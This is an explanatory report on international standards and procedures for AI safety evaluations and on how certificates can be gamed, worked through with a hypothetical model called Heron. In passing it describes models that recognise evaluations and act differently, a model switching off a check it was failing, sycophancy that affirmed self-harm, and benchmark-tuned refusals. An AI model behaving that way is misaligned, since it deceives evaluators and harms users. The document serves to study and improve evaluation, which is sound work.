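# Common international standards for AI safety evaluations, and how certification is gamed

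## What evaluation standards, certificates and gaming are

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test of an AI model or system that gives evidence of what it can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. Developers test models before release, and governments and independent researchers run their own tests. Companies and governments already base some highly consequential release decisions partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments. Governments, standards bodies and developers are now trying to agree on common testing methods, so that a result from one country can count in another.

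Buyers of ordinary goods have faced the same problem for decades. Someone who buys organic flour or certified timber cannot see the farm or the forest, so they rely on a certificate backed by an inspector or auditor. Some sellers have learnt to get the certificate without meeting the standard. Their methods are relevant to AI because readers of an AI certificate would also have to trust claims they cannot check themselves.

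Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron, which writes software and answers scientific questions, and wants to sell it in Canada, France and Japan. Heron is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Officials in all three countries want to know whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Without a common standard (one that several countries accept), the developer may have to run three different sets of tests, and a French official cannot easily tell how much a Canadian pass shows about Heron's risk.

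### What an evaluation can measure

A capability test shows what Heron can do. An evaluator might ask it questions about laboratory work with viruses, or ask it to break into a program with a security flaw. The evaluator wants the model's best performance, since a determined attacker would want it too. Evaluators draw out that performance through elicitation, which includes better prompts, extra tools, more computing time per question and sometimes further training. An evaluator who does too little elicitation will report a weaker model than the one an attacker could get. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that makers of the most advanced models can use to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of likely misusers, according to the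 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Other tests examine how Heron tends to act when it has a choice, which researchers call its propensity. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) lists flattery of the user, deception and bias as examples. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU Code also includes a tendency to hallucinate, or present invented things as fact. Such tests can miss behaviour that later appears among users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a case from April 2025. OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

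A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past a system's protections. The version of Heron that customers get, for example, will refuse certain requests, and a filter may block others. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways around the guardrails of 19 commercial systems. *Safe for Whom?* classes safeguard testing as capability testing, but the two need opposite set-ups. A capability test works best on a version with the refusals removed, while a safeguard test needs them in place just as customers will encounter them. A developer who gives evaluators only the public version therefore makes a real capability test very difficult.

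All of these tests can show that Heron has a harmful capability, but they cannot yet rule one out. If an evaluator fails to get Heron to write a working attack, Heron may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough. As Bengio and colleagues put it, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that is possible. A safety certificate for Heron would therefore mostly report that people looked for something and did not find it, unlike a refrigerator's energy label, which reports a measured quantity. Because the certificate's value depends on how they looked, Bengio and colleagues want every evaluation report to record the version of the system, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a risk.

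### Benchmarks, standards and laws

People use the word "standard" for several quite different documents, and a buyer who confuses them can draw the wrong comfort from a certificate.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring. Heron might answer 62 of 100 virology questions correctly. The benchmark alone does not specify whether Heron gets one attempt or ten, or whether it can search the web, so two laboratories that choose differently will report different scores for the same model. A test method standard specifies how to measure a property, including these choices, so that laboratories in different countries run the same test.

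A management system standard applies to an organisation. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A certificate under it is evidence about how a company runs its AI processes, but a customer who reads "ISO certified" on the developer's website could easily mistake it for a test result for Heron.

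Standards, unlike laws, are voluntary by default. But once a law refers to a standard, following it can become compulsory in practice, as Schiff (2026) points out in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*. Schiff worries that this weakens accountability, because legislators hand decisions to technical bodies that are fairly opaque and that industry has sometimes captured.

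Any of these documents except a bare benchmark can contain two sorts of requirement. One is a process requirement, which prescribes steps. The EU Code has many. For instance, a signatory must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and attach a version number and a list of changes to every update. An auditor can check such steps quickly, but a company can complete them all and still release a dangerous model. Schiff warns of superficial compliance where the requirements are badly designed.

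An outcome requirement sets a result that the product must reach and leaves the method open. One example is "Heron must refuse at least 99 per cent of these requests". Such requirements are closer to what the public cares about, but Schiff finds them hard to audit and open to gaming, and someone has to defend the number. ISO and IEC have published technical reports on testing robustness and assessing bias, but Schiff observes that such documents often don't set a precise threshold. Many standards mix the two kinds of requirement.

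### From the standard to the buyer

Conformity assessment is any activity that shows whether something meets stated requirements, such as testing, inspection, audit or certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, classifies these activities by who performs them.

If Heron's developer tests Heron, that is first-party assessment. It remains first-party if the developer hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, so many reviews described as "external" are actually first-party. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a Japanese hospital group that tries Heron out before buying it. ISO/IEC also include regulators in this category, reasoning that regulators represent users' interests. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.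 Under these definitions, only a third party can certify. A company's statement about its own product is a declaration, although many writers loosely call it "self-certification".

The EU Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. A developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

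For Heron the full chain might run as follows.

1. A committee agrees a standard, with a test method and a pass mark.
2. A laboratory tests a particular version of Heron by that method and writes up the results.
3. A certification body reviews the results, decides whether Heron meets the requirements, and issues a certificate for a defined scope, say version 2.1 with its filter switched on.
4. A bank in Tokyo reads the certificate and buys.
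5. The certification body repeats some of its checks while the certificate is valid, which is surveillance, and suspends or withdraws the certificate if Heron no longer passes.

Certification across borders also relies on accreditation, in which an authoritative body recognises a laboratory or certifier as competent and impartial, and mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's results. The bank sees almost none of this process. It has not met the committee or watched the test, and it may not notice that its copy of Heron is version 2.3. ISO/IEC also caution that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

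### Why sellers and buyers want certificates

The classic explanation is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), an economics paper about what happens when sellers know more than buyers. Its example is used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

Suppose the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot see x, so all cars sell at one price, p. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. At a price of 1, for example, the average car for sale has quality 0.5, and buyers value it at 0.75. Whatever the price, the average car for sale is worth a quarter less to buyers than they would pay, so nobody buys and the market disappears, even though every sale could have benefited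 both sides.

Suppose Heron's developer spent a year on safety work, while a rival spent a week and makes the same claims. If customers can't tell the two models apart, they will pay the same for both, and the careful developer will have wasted its money. A certificate that only careful developers can get fixes this. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification among the institutions that counteract the problem, and adds, in discussing schools, that the certifier must be credible.

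AI is in some ways harder to judge than cars, whose owners at least learn how they perform by driving them. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can discover "credence attributes", such as bias, only through many observations or at great cost. They cannot discover "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly a developer tested its model, without inside information.

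The lemons argument only partly supports AI safety certificates, because it assumes that bad quality harms the buyer. A bank that buys Heron is harmed if Heron gives it wrong answers. But if Heron helps a stranger make a weapon, the bank loses nothing in particular, so it has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses. For risks of that kind, the certificate reader who matters is a government. The argument also doesn't show that a minimum standard should be compulsory. Metzger modelled markets of this type in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and found that a minimum quality standard may or may not benefit society, so a lemons problem alone doesn't justify one.

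### Gaming, and two ways for a certificate to fail

When a certificate is worth money, applicants have a financial incentive to get it cheaply. Gaming means obtaining a favourable result without having the property the result is meant to show. It takes the same four forms in AI as in timber or carbon credits.

- The seller influences the examiner. Heron's developer picks the laboratory, pays it, and lets it know that next year's contract depends on a smooth result.
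- The seller falsifies the record. The developer leaves failed runs out of the file, or reports tests that nobody carried out.
- The seller writes the rules or chooses favourable ones. The developer's staff sit on the committee and argue for a lenient pass mark, or the developer shops among several schemes for the easiest.
- The seller tunes the product to the test. The developer trains Heron on questions very like those in the benchmark until it refuses them all, while it still answers the same questions in different words.

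Tuning can happen without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues report that some recent models can recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently when they do.

Drawing on research into corporate certification, Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways certification can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate is inaccurate because the holder does not do what was certified. In "means-ends decoupling", the holder meets every criterion, but the intended benefit does not follow because the criteria were the wrong ones.

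Pressure on examiners and false records lead to the first failure, and lenient rules lead to the second. Tuning to the test can lead to either, depending on what the certificate claims. A certificate stating only that Heron refused 99 per cent of a list of requests is accurate, so the fault lies in the criterion, but one stating that Heron will not help to build a weapon is false. Both failures can also occur without cheating, through an assessor's honest mistake or a committee's poor understanding of the problem.

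To prevent inaccurate certificates, Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence rather than rely on the applicant's documents, and serious consequences for those who fail. For Heron, gathering independent evidence would mean rerunning the tests, which is much more demanding than reading the developer's report. Cihon and colleagues also give some reason to think that certification can work. Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, found that certified firms were more likely to have the standard's practices in place, and that firms with those practices had better environmental performance. These findings are correlations, and other studies in the same review found that firms with higher revenues adopt standards more fully because they can afford to, so differences between the firms may explain some of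 the results.

Badly chosen criteria need other remedies. A criterion can be too uniform. For example, a rule that developers must use a certain demographically diverse dataset will hold them back once a better one exists. A criterion can also cause harm elsewhere, as when a higher performance standard requires more computing power and therefore more energy, or be so rigid that it blocks a better solution. Cihon and colleagues suggest having an expert body review the criteria regularly, or having a scheme expire unless someone updates it.

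## How international standards bodies agree a text

The criteria behind an international certificate for Heron would probably come from SC 42, the committee on AI that ISO and IEC run together. According to ISO, the committee dates from 2017 and has the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as its secretariat. Each country has one vote and takes part through its national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or ANSI in the United States. Many of these bodies are private associations, so a country's vote is not necessarily its government's.

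### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC *Directives, Part 1* (2026) set out the procedure. A national body that joins a committee as a participating member, or P-member, must vote and contribute to meetings. A national body that only observes, or does not join at all, can still vote on the later drafts.

Suppose Japan's standards body proposes a method for testing whether models such as Heron give useful help with biological weapons. The committee's participating members (P-members) normally have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal. Two-thirds of those voting must support it, and at least five of the supporters must promise to provide experts (four in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members). Experts from only five countries may therefore write the first text.

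A working group drafts the text. National bodies and some outside organisations appoint its members, and the experts from national bodies act in a personal capacity, not as delegates. Once the group agrees on a working draft, the whole committee has eight to 16 weeks to comment on it, sometimes over several rounds. There is usually no vote at this stage. The chair judges whether the participating members (P-members) have reached consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an opponent is important enough to count. They must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they can go ahead if they fail.

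Next comes the enquiry stage, when every national body has 12 weeks to vote. A draft passes if it meets two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it needs technical changes, national bodies may vote again on a final draft, for six weeks and under the same two tests. They can only approve or reject the final draft, because ISO/IEC allow no further technical changes.

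At their default lengths, these four periods total 38 weeks, excluding drafting. ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, although a full standard can get one extension of up to a year. Time spent testing a method across laboratories doesn't count towards the limit. That exemption would matter for Japan's proposal, because nobody can tell whether different laboratories will get the same result for Heron until several have tried.

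### A draft with two-thirds support can fail

Suppose 30 P-members vote on Japan's draft, 20 for and 10 against. Exactly two-thirds are in favour, so the draft passes the first test. Ten countries outside the committee also vote, six for and four against. That makes 14 negative votes out of 40, or 35 per cent, so the draft fails.

The quarter test is often the harder one to pass. If only the 30 P-members had voted, 10 negatives would have been 33 per cent, and the draft would still have failed. With 10 P-members opposed, it can pass only if at least ten outsiders vote in favour, plus three more for every outsider who votes against. ISO points out that the quarter test gives a say to countries that had no part in writing the text.

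Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. Suppose again that only the P-members vote, and that four of the ten opponents object on political grounds without giving technical comments. The count becomes 20 to 6, the negative share falls to 23 per cent, and the draft passes.

ISO/IEC 29500, Microsoft's format for office documents, failed the tests in a September 2007 ballot despite its very powerful sponsor. The committee then met to work through the comments, and national bodies had 30 days to change their votes. The draft then passed, with 75 per cent of P-members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes negative, the trade magazine Quality Digest reported.

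### Technical Specifications

A committee whose draft fails can revise it, cancel it, or try to publish it as a Technical Specification, which ISO/IEC also offer for subjects that are still developing. A Technical Specification can skip the enquiry stage and needs only an eight-week ballot and approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. The quarter test doesn't apply, so Japan's draft, with 20 votes to 10, would pass.

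| Document | Vote needed to publish | Can it set requirements? | How long before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | Yes | Five years at most for a first edition |
| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Yes | Five years at most for a first edition |
| Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority of P-members voting | Yes | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
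| Technical Report | Simple majority of P-members voting | No | Five years at most for a first edition |

ISO and IEC allow competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions, provided that none conflicts with an existing International Standard. Two developers could therefore both claim to follow an ISO/IEC document on the same subject and have done different things. A customer who sees "ISO/IEC TS" on a certificate is unlikely to know that a TS requires less agreement than an International Standard.

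### The series on testing AI

ISO/IEC's main project on AI testing is the 42119 series. The four parts described here are all Technical Specifications, and only one has definitely been published.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* came out in November 2025 and adapts an older series on software testing to AI. The tester identifies the system's risks first and then chooses tests to suit them. Members voted on the final draft between June and August 2025. It covers tests of data quality and of the model itself, and includes an example risk assessment as an annex. With Part 2, laboratories in Canada and France could plan and document their tests of Heron in much the same way, but still ask it different questions.

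Part 3 covers what ISO/IEC call verification and validation analysis, which comprises mathematical proof, simulation, and evaluation by means such as statistics and benchmarks. The draft does not specify a single approach for all AI systems. Members voted on the draft from July to September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. Any technical change after such a vote requires another ballot, and ISO/IEC issued a second final draft in 2026.

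Part 7 is about red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025. Its scope includes planning the attacks, carrying them out and reporting the findings. In August 2026 DIN still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage before a draft goes to the committee for comment. Under the 36-month rule, the project has until April 2028 to reach its final ballot.

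Part 8 is the closest to what Heron's buyers would want, because it covers generative AI. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), from the government agency Enterprise Singapore, presented it as the first international standard of its kind. SC 42 discussed it in Singapore that April, at a meeting where more than 35 national bodies were expected. The announcement was somewhat premature, because in June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed Part 8 as an approved work item with a working group's draft, and as a Technical Specification.

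The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* describes the problem well. Assessment methods are fragmented, and developers themselves are asking for consistent ones. But the standard would cover only systems that take and produce text, so it would not fully cover a version of Heron that interprets images. It would also leave out some attacks, such as poisoning the training data. Most importantly, it would not fix quantities such as the minimum number of prompts, so two laboratories could both follow Part 8 even if one tried 50 prompts on Heron and the other tried 50,000.

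Judging by these scopes, the series will make tests easier to compare on paper, but it will provide much less guidance on how hard a tester must try or what result is good enough.

### How trade law gives a standard force

ISO/IEC texts are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) gives them some indirect legal force through its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Under Article 2.4, a government writing a mandatory technical regulation must base it on any relevant international standard that exists or is nearly complete, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation follows an international standard and serves an aim such as safety or national security, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another country can try to rebut this presumption.

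These rules can decide disputes. The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for one species, although an international food standard allowed exporters to sell other species under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in its favour in 2002. Canada might bring a similar case if the EU ignored an international test method and made Heron's developer use a different one.

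The WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade has six principles for developing international standards, which ISO/IEC reproduce in their *Directives*: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body found that a group which countries could join only by invitation was not open, and so was not an international standardising body. Guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes with limited membership, could well fail to qualify as an international standard for the same reason, even though several countries contribute to it.

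It is unclear whether the agreement covers Heron at all, because it applies to products and excludes services. A robot with a model inside it is clearly a product, but Heron's customers in Tokyo would send their questions over a network to a computer in another country, which looks more like a service. WTO members have never settled how to classify software that crosses borders electronically. The WTO's separate agreement on services has much weaker rules about international standards.

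Even if the agreement applies, it can harmonise only what the standard contains. Two governments could both base their rules on Part 8 and still require very different numbers of prompts.

### The European route

The EU gives standards legal effect more directly. Its AI Act sets broad requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, for high-risk systems like those that sort job applicants. In May 2023 the European Commission issued a standardisation request asking two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards and can adopt an ISO/IEC text where one is suitable.

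When a standard is ready, the Commission checks it and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that meets it gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can prove compliance another way, but that is usually more work and less certain.

JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work, including letting some drafts go to publication without a final vote. The EU also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that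 already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

So far, this does little for Heron's biological-weapons test, because the 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models. The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on such models. Their developers can use the Code of Practice instead, but following it does not bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

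### Is this the right process for AI?

The process can be slow. Part 2 appears to have begun under another number, which ISO/IEC registered in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. If so, it took three years and nine months. Part 3 also seems to have had an earlier number, under which it was at the pre-draft stage in July 2022, and it was still a draft in 2026. The hosts of the Singapore meeting acknowledged the difficulty. *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (Ler, 2026) reported that Ng Cher Pong, head of the country's media and technology regulator, put keeping pace with AI first among his three priorities for standards.

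Advice on planning a test and recording its results will probably still be sound after a four-year delay, but a list of virology questions will not, because by then models may have seen the questions in training or all be able to answer them. A slow committee therefore has good reason to write in general terms, but general terms don't make a Canadian result comparable with a French one. ISO and IEC have a partial remedy in maintenance agencies, which look after standards that need frequent changes, and in standards in database form. A committee could agree on the method once and let a maintenance agency replace the questions.

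Another worry is that large companies have too much influence. One vote per country makes it hard for a single firm to win the final ballot. But the working group develops most of the content, and its experts need time and usually an employer willing to pay for it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, reports that it is contributing to Part 8 and that Part 3 cites its benchmarks as examples. This is not improper, and a committee without such people would know less about testing, but some of those who help write the standard have a stake in which tests it favours.

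Companies can also influence a country's vote by joining the national committee that decides it. ISO and IEC require national bodies to take account of all relevant interests in their country but let them decide how. During the 2007 ballot on Microsoft's document format, some of the company's business partners joined the Swedish committee shortly before it voted in favour. Sweden's standards institute later annulled the result because one participant had voted more than once.

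Smaller and poorer countries are likely to have the least influence. About 35 national bodies were at the Singapore meeting, while the WTO has 166 members.

The objection about values is harder to answer by improving the procedure. Suppose a committee has to decide how often Heron may refuse a legitimate question from a vaccine researcher to block a few more dangerous ones. Experts can measure both error rates, but the choice between them depends on how much one values medical research relative to protection from a rare catastrophe. The voting rules press national bodies to state such disagreements in technical terms. If a national body votes no and its comments are not clearly technical, the committee's manager has to discuss the vote with that body, and a dispute can go to ISO's or IEC's management board.

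ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, responded to this kind of criticism in the Seoul Statement, issued at a summit on AI standards in December 2025. They promised to take more account of AI's social effects and human rights, and to include a wider range of people in the work. According to ISS, Serbia's standards body, representatives of the German testing company TÜV also argued at the summit that testing and certification should be specific to context. The statement does not change the voting rules. A clearer solution would be for the standard to specify how to measure the two error rates and for legislators to set the acceptable levels. Part 8 leaves room for this by omitting numbers, but if no government sets them, the developer or its laboratory will.

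Researchers at the University of Oxford have proposed dividing the work according to how settled it is. Bodies such as ISO and IEC would keep to the "trailing edge", where experts already largely agree, and faster intermediaries would handle the newest methods. Part 2 fits the trailing edge well, since planning and documenting a test were familiar tasks long before generative AI. Experts do not yet largely agree on the best way to draw out Heron's full ability in biology, so an early standard on it might commit laboratories to weak methods for years.

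The drawback is that the newest methods are the ones governments most need for frontier models. Under the proposal, these methods would sit, at least for a time, with groups that need not give every country a vote and whose documents may not count as international standards under WTO rules. Someone would also have to decide when a method has settled enough to move. ISO and IEC already have a modest version of that step. A committee can publish a Technical Specification while a subject is still developing and later convert it into a full standard. Starting the conversion takes a two-thirds vote, and the text must then pass the two tests at the enquiry stage.

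## How test methods are made comparable between countries

ISO/IEC documents leave some choices about testing to laboratories. Government institutes have addressed these choices in more detail than the standards committees have, mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. NAAIMES publishes guidance and runs joint tests but does not certify models.

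The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. For example, evaluators should state their objective before they start, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, and report the uncertainty in their results. The US standards agency NIST described the consensus more cautiously, as preliminary, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Few evaluators would object to any of the points, but none is specific enough to make two evaluators' scores match.

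### What two institutes have to fix

If the Canadian and French institutes both test whether Heron could help someone build a biological weapon, their tests could differ in at least eight ways.

| Choice | How the two tests might differ |
|---|---|
| Objective | Canada wants the most that a skilled attacker could get from Heron; France wants what an ordinary user would get |
| Construct (the ability they want to measure) | Canada measures knowledge of virology; France measures skill at fixing failed experiments |
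| Test items | Canada uses a public set of questions; France writes its own |
| Prompts and settings | Canada lets Heron reason for longer before it answers |
| Elicitation effort | France spends three weeks improving its prompts; Canada spends an afternoon |
| Scoring | Canada gives credit for partly correct answers |
| Number of trials | France asks each question ten times and counts the best answer |
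| Reporting | Canada publishes the range of uncertainty; France publishes only an average |

The number of trials alone can greatly change a score. If Heron solves a task on 20 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten, so either figure could accurately describe the same model.

### The NAAIMES guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and score them automatically, often with a second language model as judge.

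The evaluator begins with the purpose of the test and then precisely defines the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. If the construct has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately. For example, Heron might fail a virology question because it misread a table, and a single score would hide that. The evaluator should also explain why success on these tasks is evidence of how a model would perform in the real world, which is the problem of construct validity.

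The next step is to choose a benchmark. NAAIMES advises evaluators to read some of the questions themselves and to check their number, variety and difficulty. If all the leading models score near the top, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. A human baseline also helps, because a score of 10 per cent could be poor or impressive, depending on how experts do. Evaluators should also consider contamination, since a model trained on the questions may score higher than it would on new ones.

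The evaluator then designs the protocol, which is the full procedure for asking questions and marking answers. NAAIMES distinguishes between generating answers and scoring them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and the same graders, but how strictly to standardise generation depends on the objective. An evaluator who wants to know whether one prompt works better on Heron than on a rival has to give both models the same prompt. When the aim is to measure the most that each model can do, using the same prompt could understate what the rival can do, because the prompt may suit Heron better.

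This makes sense for comparing two models, but it causes a problem when two countries test the same one. If both want to measure Heron's maximum score, and France gets a higher score because it found better prompts, then France's figure is probably closer to it. Canada could match that figure only by using France's prompts or working equally hard to find its own. For this kind of test, institutes need to share their elicitation methods as well as their questions.

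An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that suit only those questions. NAAIMES calls mixing tuning and final data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with four, tune the prompts on 146, and keep 50 unseen for the final score. However, a score from 50 questions is about twice as uncertain as a score from all 200. NAAIMES accepts that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

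Evaluators should record every setting that could affect the answers, including whether the safeguards were on and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of the way a provider processes requests in batches. Evaluators should also record the provider, since nominally the same model can have different abilities depending on which company hosts it, perhaps because one has compressed it to save money.

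NAAIMES recommends small trials before the full run, version numbers for the test code, and complete logs of inputs and outputs. Someone should then read the transcripts, because a model may have found the answers online or switched off a check it was failing, and neither would show up in an average score. The model may also have recognised the test. If Heron writes that it thinks it is being evaluated, the evaluator should report that, although the absence of such a statement would not prove that Heron hadn't recognised the test. If Heron scores far below the developer's own figure, the evaluator may have a faulty copy of the model.

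The guidance leaves out a great deal:

- agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps
- attempts to get past safeguards
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- assessments that need a specialist's judgement
- human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model and without it
- open-world evaluations, a newer field
- how to build a new test
- how to interpret the results.

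Several of these are central to the question about Heron. An uplift study would give more direct evidence than a virology quiz, and a government also needs to know whether the safeguards hold. The lack of guidance on interpretation matters just as much, because Canada and France could follow every step, agree that Heron scores 70 per cent, and still disagree about whether that score is dangerous. NAAIMES plans more guidance, particularly on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

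### The American and European texts

NAAIMES built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which NIST released as a draft for comment in early 2026. It took three principles for designing a protocol from the draft: comparability, realistic conditions and control of costs. It also repeatedly refers readers to the draft for detail on settings, scoring, code and agents. NAAIMES adds guidance mostly for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation". Both texts are voluntary, but an American laboratory that follows NIST and a Japanese one that follows NAAIMES should work in broadly similar ways.

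The EU Code of Practice places firmer duties on developers who sign it. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security Chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For Heron, internal validity would mean that the score reflects what the model did on the test and not a software fault or a leaked answer. External validity would mean that the result also holds in conditions outside the test, and reproducibility would mean that another team could repeat the work and get a consistent result.

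The NAAIMES steps would help a developer with internal validity (reading transcripts), external validity (realistic prompts) and reproducibility (logs and version numbers). But they would help only with automated tests of capability, and the Code also covers a model's tendencies, so a developer who followed NAAIMES perfectly would have done only part of what the Code requires.

### When is a gap a real disagreement?

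Suppose Canada and France each put 200 questions to the model Heron. It answers 124 (62 per cent) correctly in Canada's test and 140 (70 per cent) in France's. Luck in the choice of questions could explain the gap, even if neither country made a mistake.

If the two sets of questions are independent samples of the same kind, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

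√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

The gap of 8 points is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the 2 or so that researchers usually want before they rule out chance. If the two methods were equivalent, a gap at least this large would occur about 9 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the institutes' scores runs from about −1 to +17 points. The French method might really produce scores 17 points higher, so the result doesn't show that the institutes agree. Each institute would need roughly 550 questions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points. Few tests will be that long, because good questions on dangerous biology are expensive to write.

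The comparison is more precise if both institutes use the same 200 questions, because they can then ignore those on which they got the same result. Suppose their results differ on 40 questions, and Heron answers 28 of them correctly only in France and 12 only in Canada. The gap is still 16 questions, but its standard error is now √40, or about 6.3 questions, so the gap is 2.5 standard errors. Chance is now an unlikely explanation, and the institutes should look for a difference in their prompts, settings or scoring.

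Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that scores 87 per cent may be no better. Adding questions narrows the interval but does not correct for a bad prompt or a lenient judge.

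### What happened when institutes tested together

NAAIMES members have run several joint exercises to find out what causes such differences, and they were more interested in the methods than in the scores.

The exercise on languages was mainly a trial of common scoring, because Singapore ran the main tests and other members graded the answers in their own languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated over 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and used them to test Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, in ten languages. On average, human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

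A third model also graded the answers, but its reliability varied by language. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu, but on no more than 5 per cent in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway, which the model accepted. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model passed the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human grader thought it encouraged the plan. If Japan used human graders and France used the model, their results would differ even if Heron behaved identically in both countries.

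Human graders also apply their own country's law and customs, so even a perfectly translated question can measure different things in different countries. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer tested misuse in that setting.

Agents proved harder to grade. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models that carried out 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others gave the agent a chance to leak private information. One model behaved safely on 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 14 to 35 per cent. Two other models judged the results. The better judge disagreed with humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the worse one on 23 to 41 per cent. The human graders were sometimes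 unsure too, for instance about whether it is safe for an agent to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

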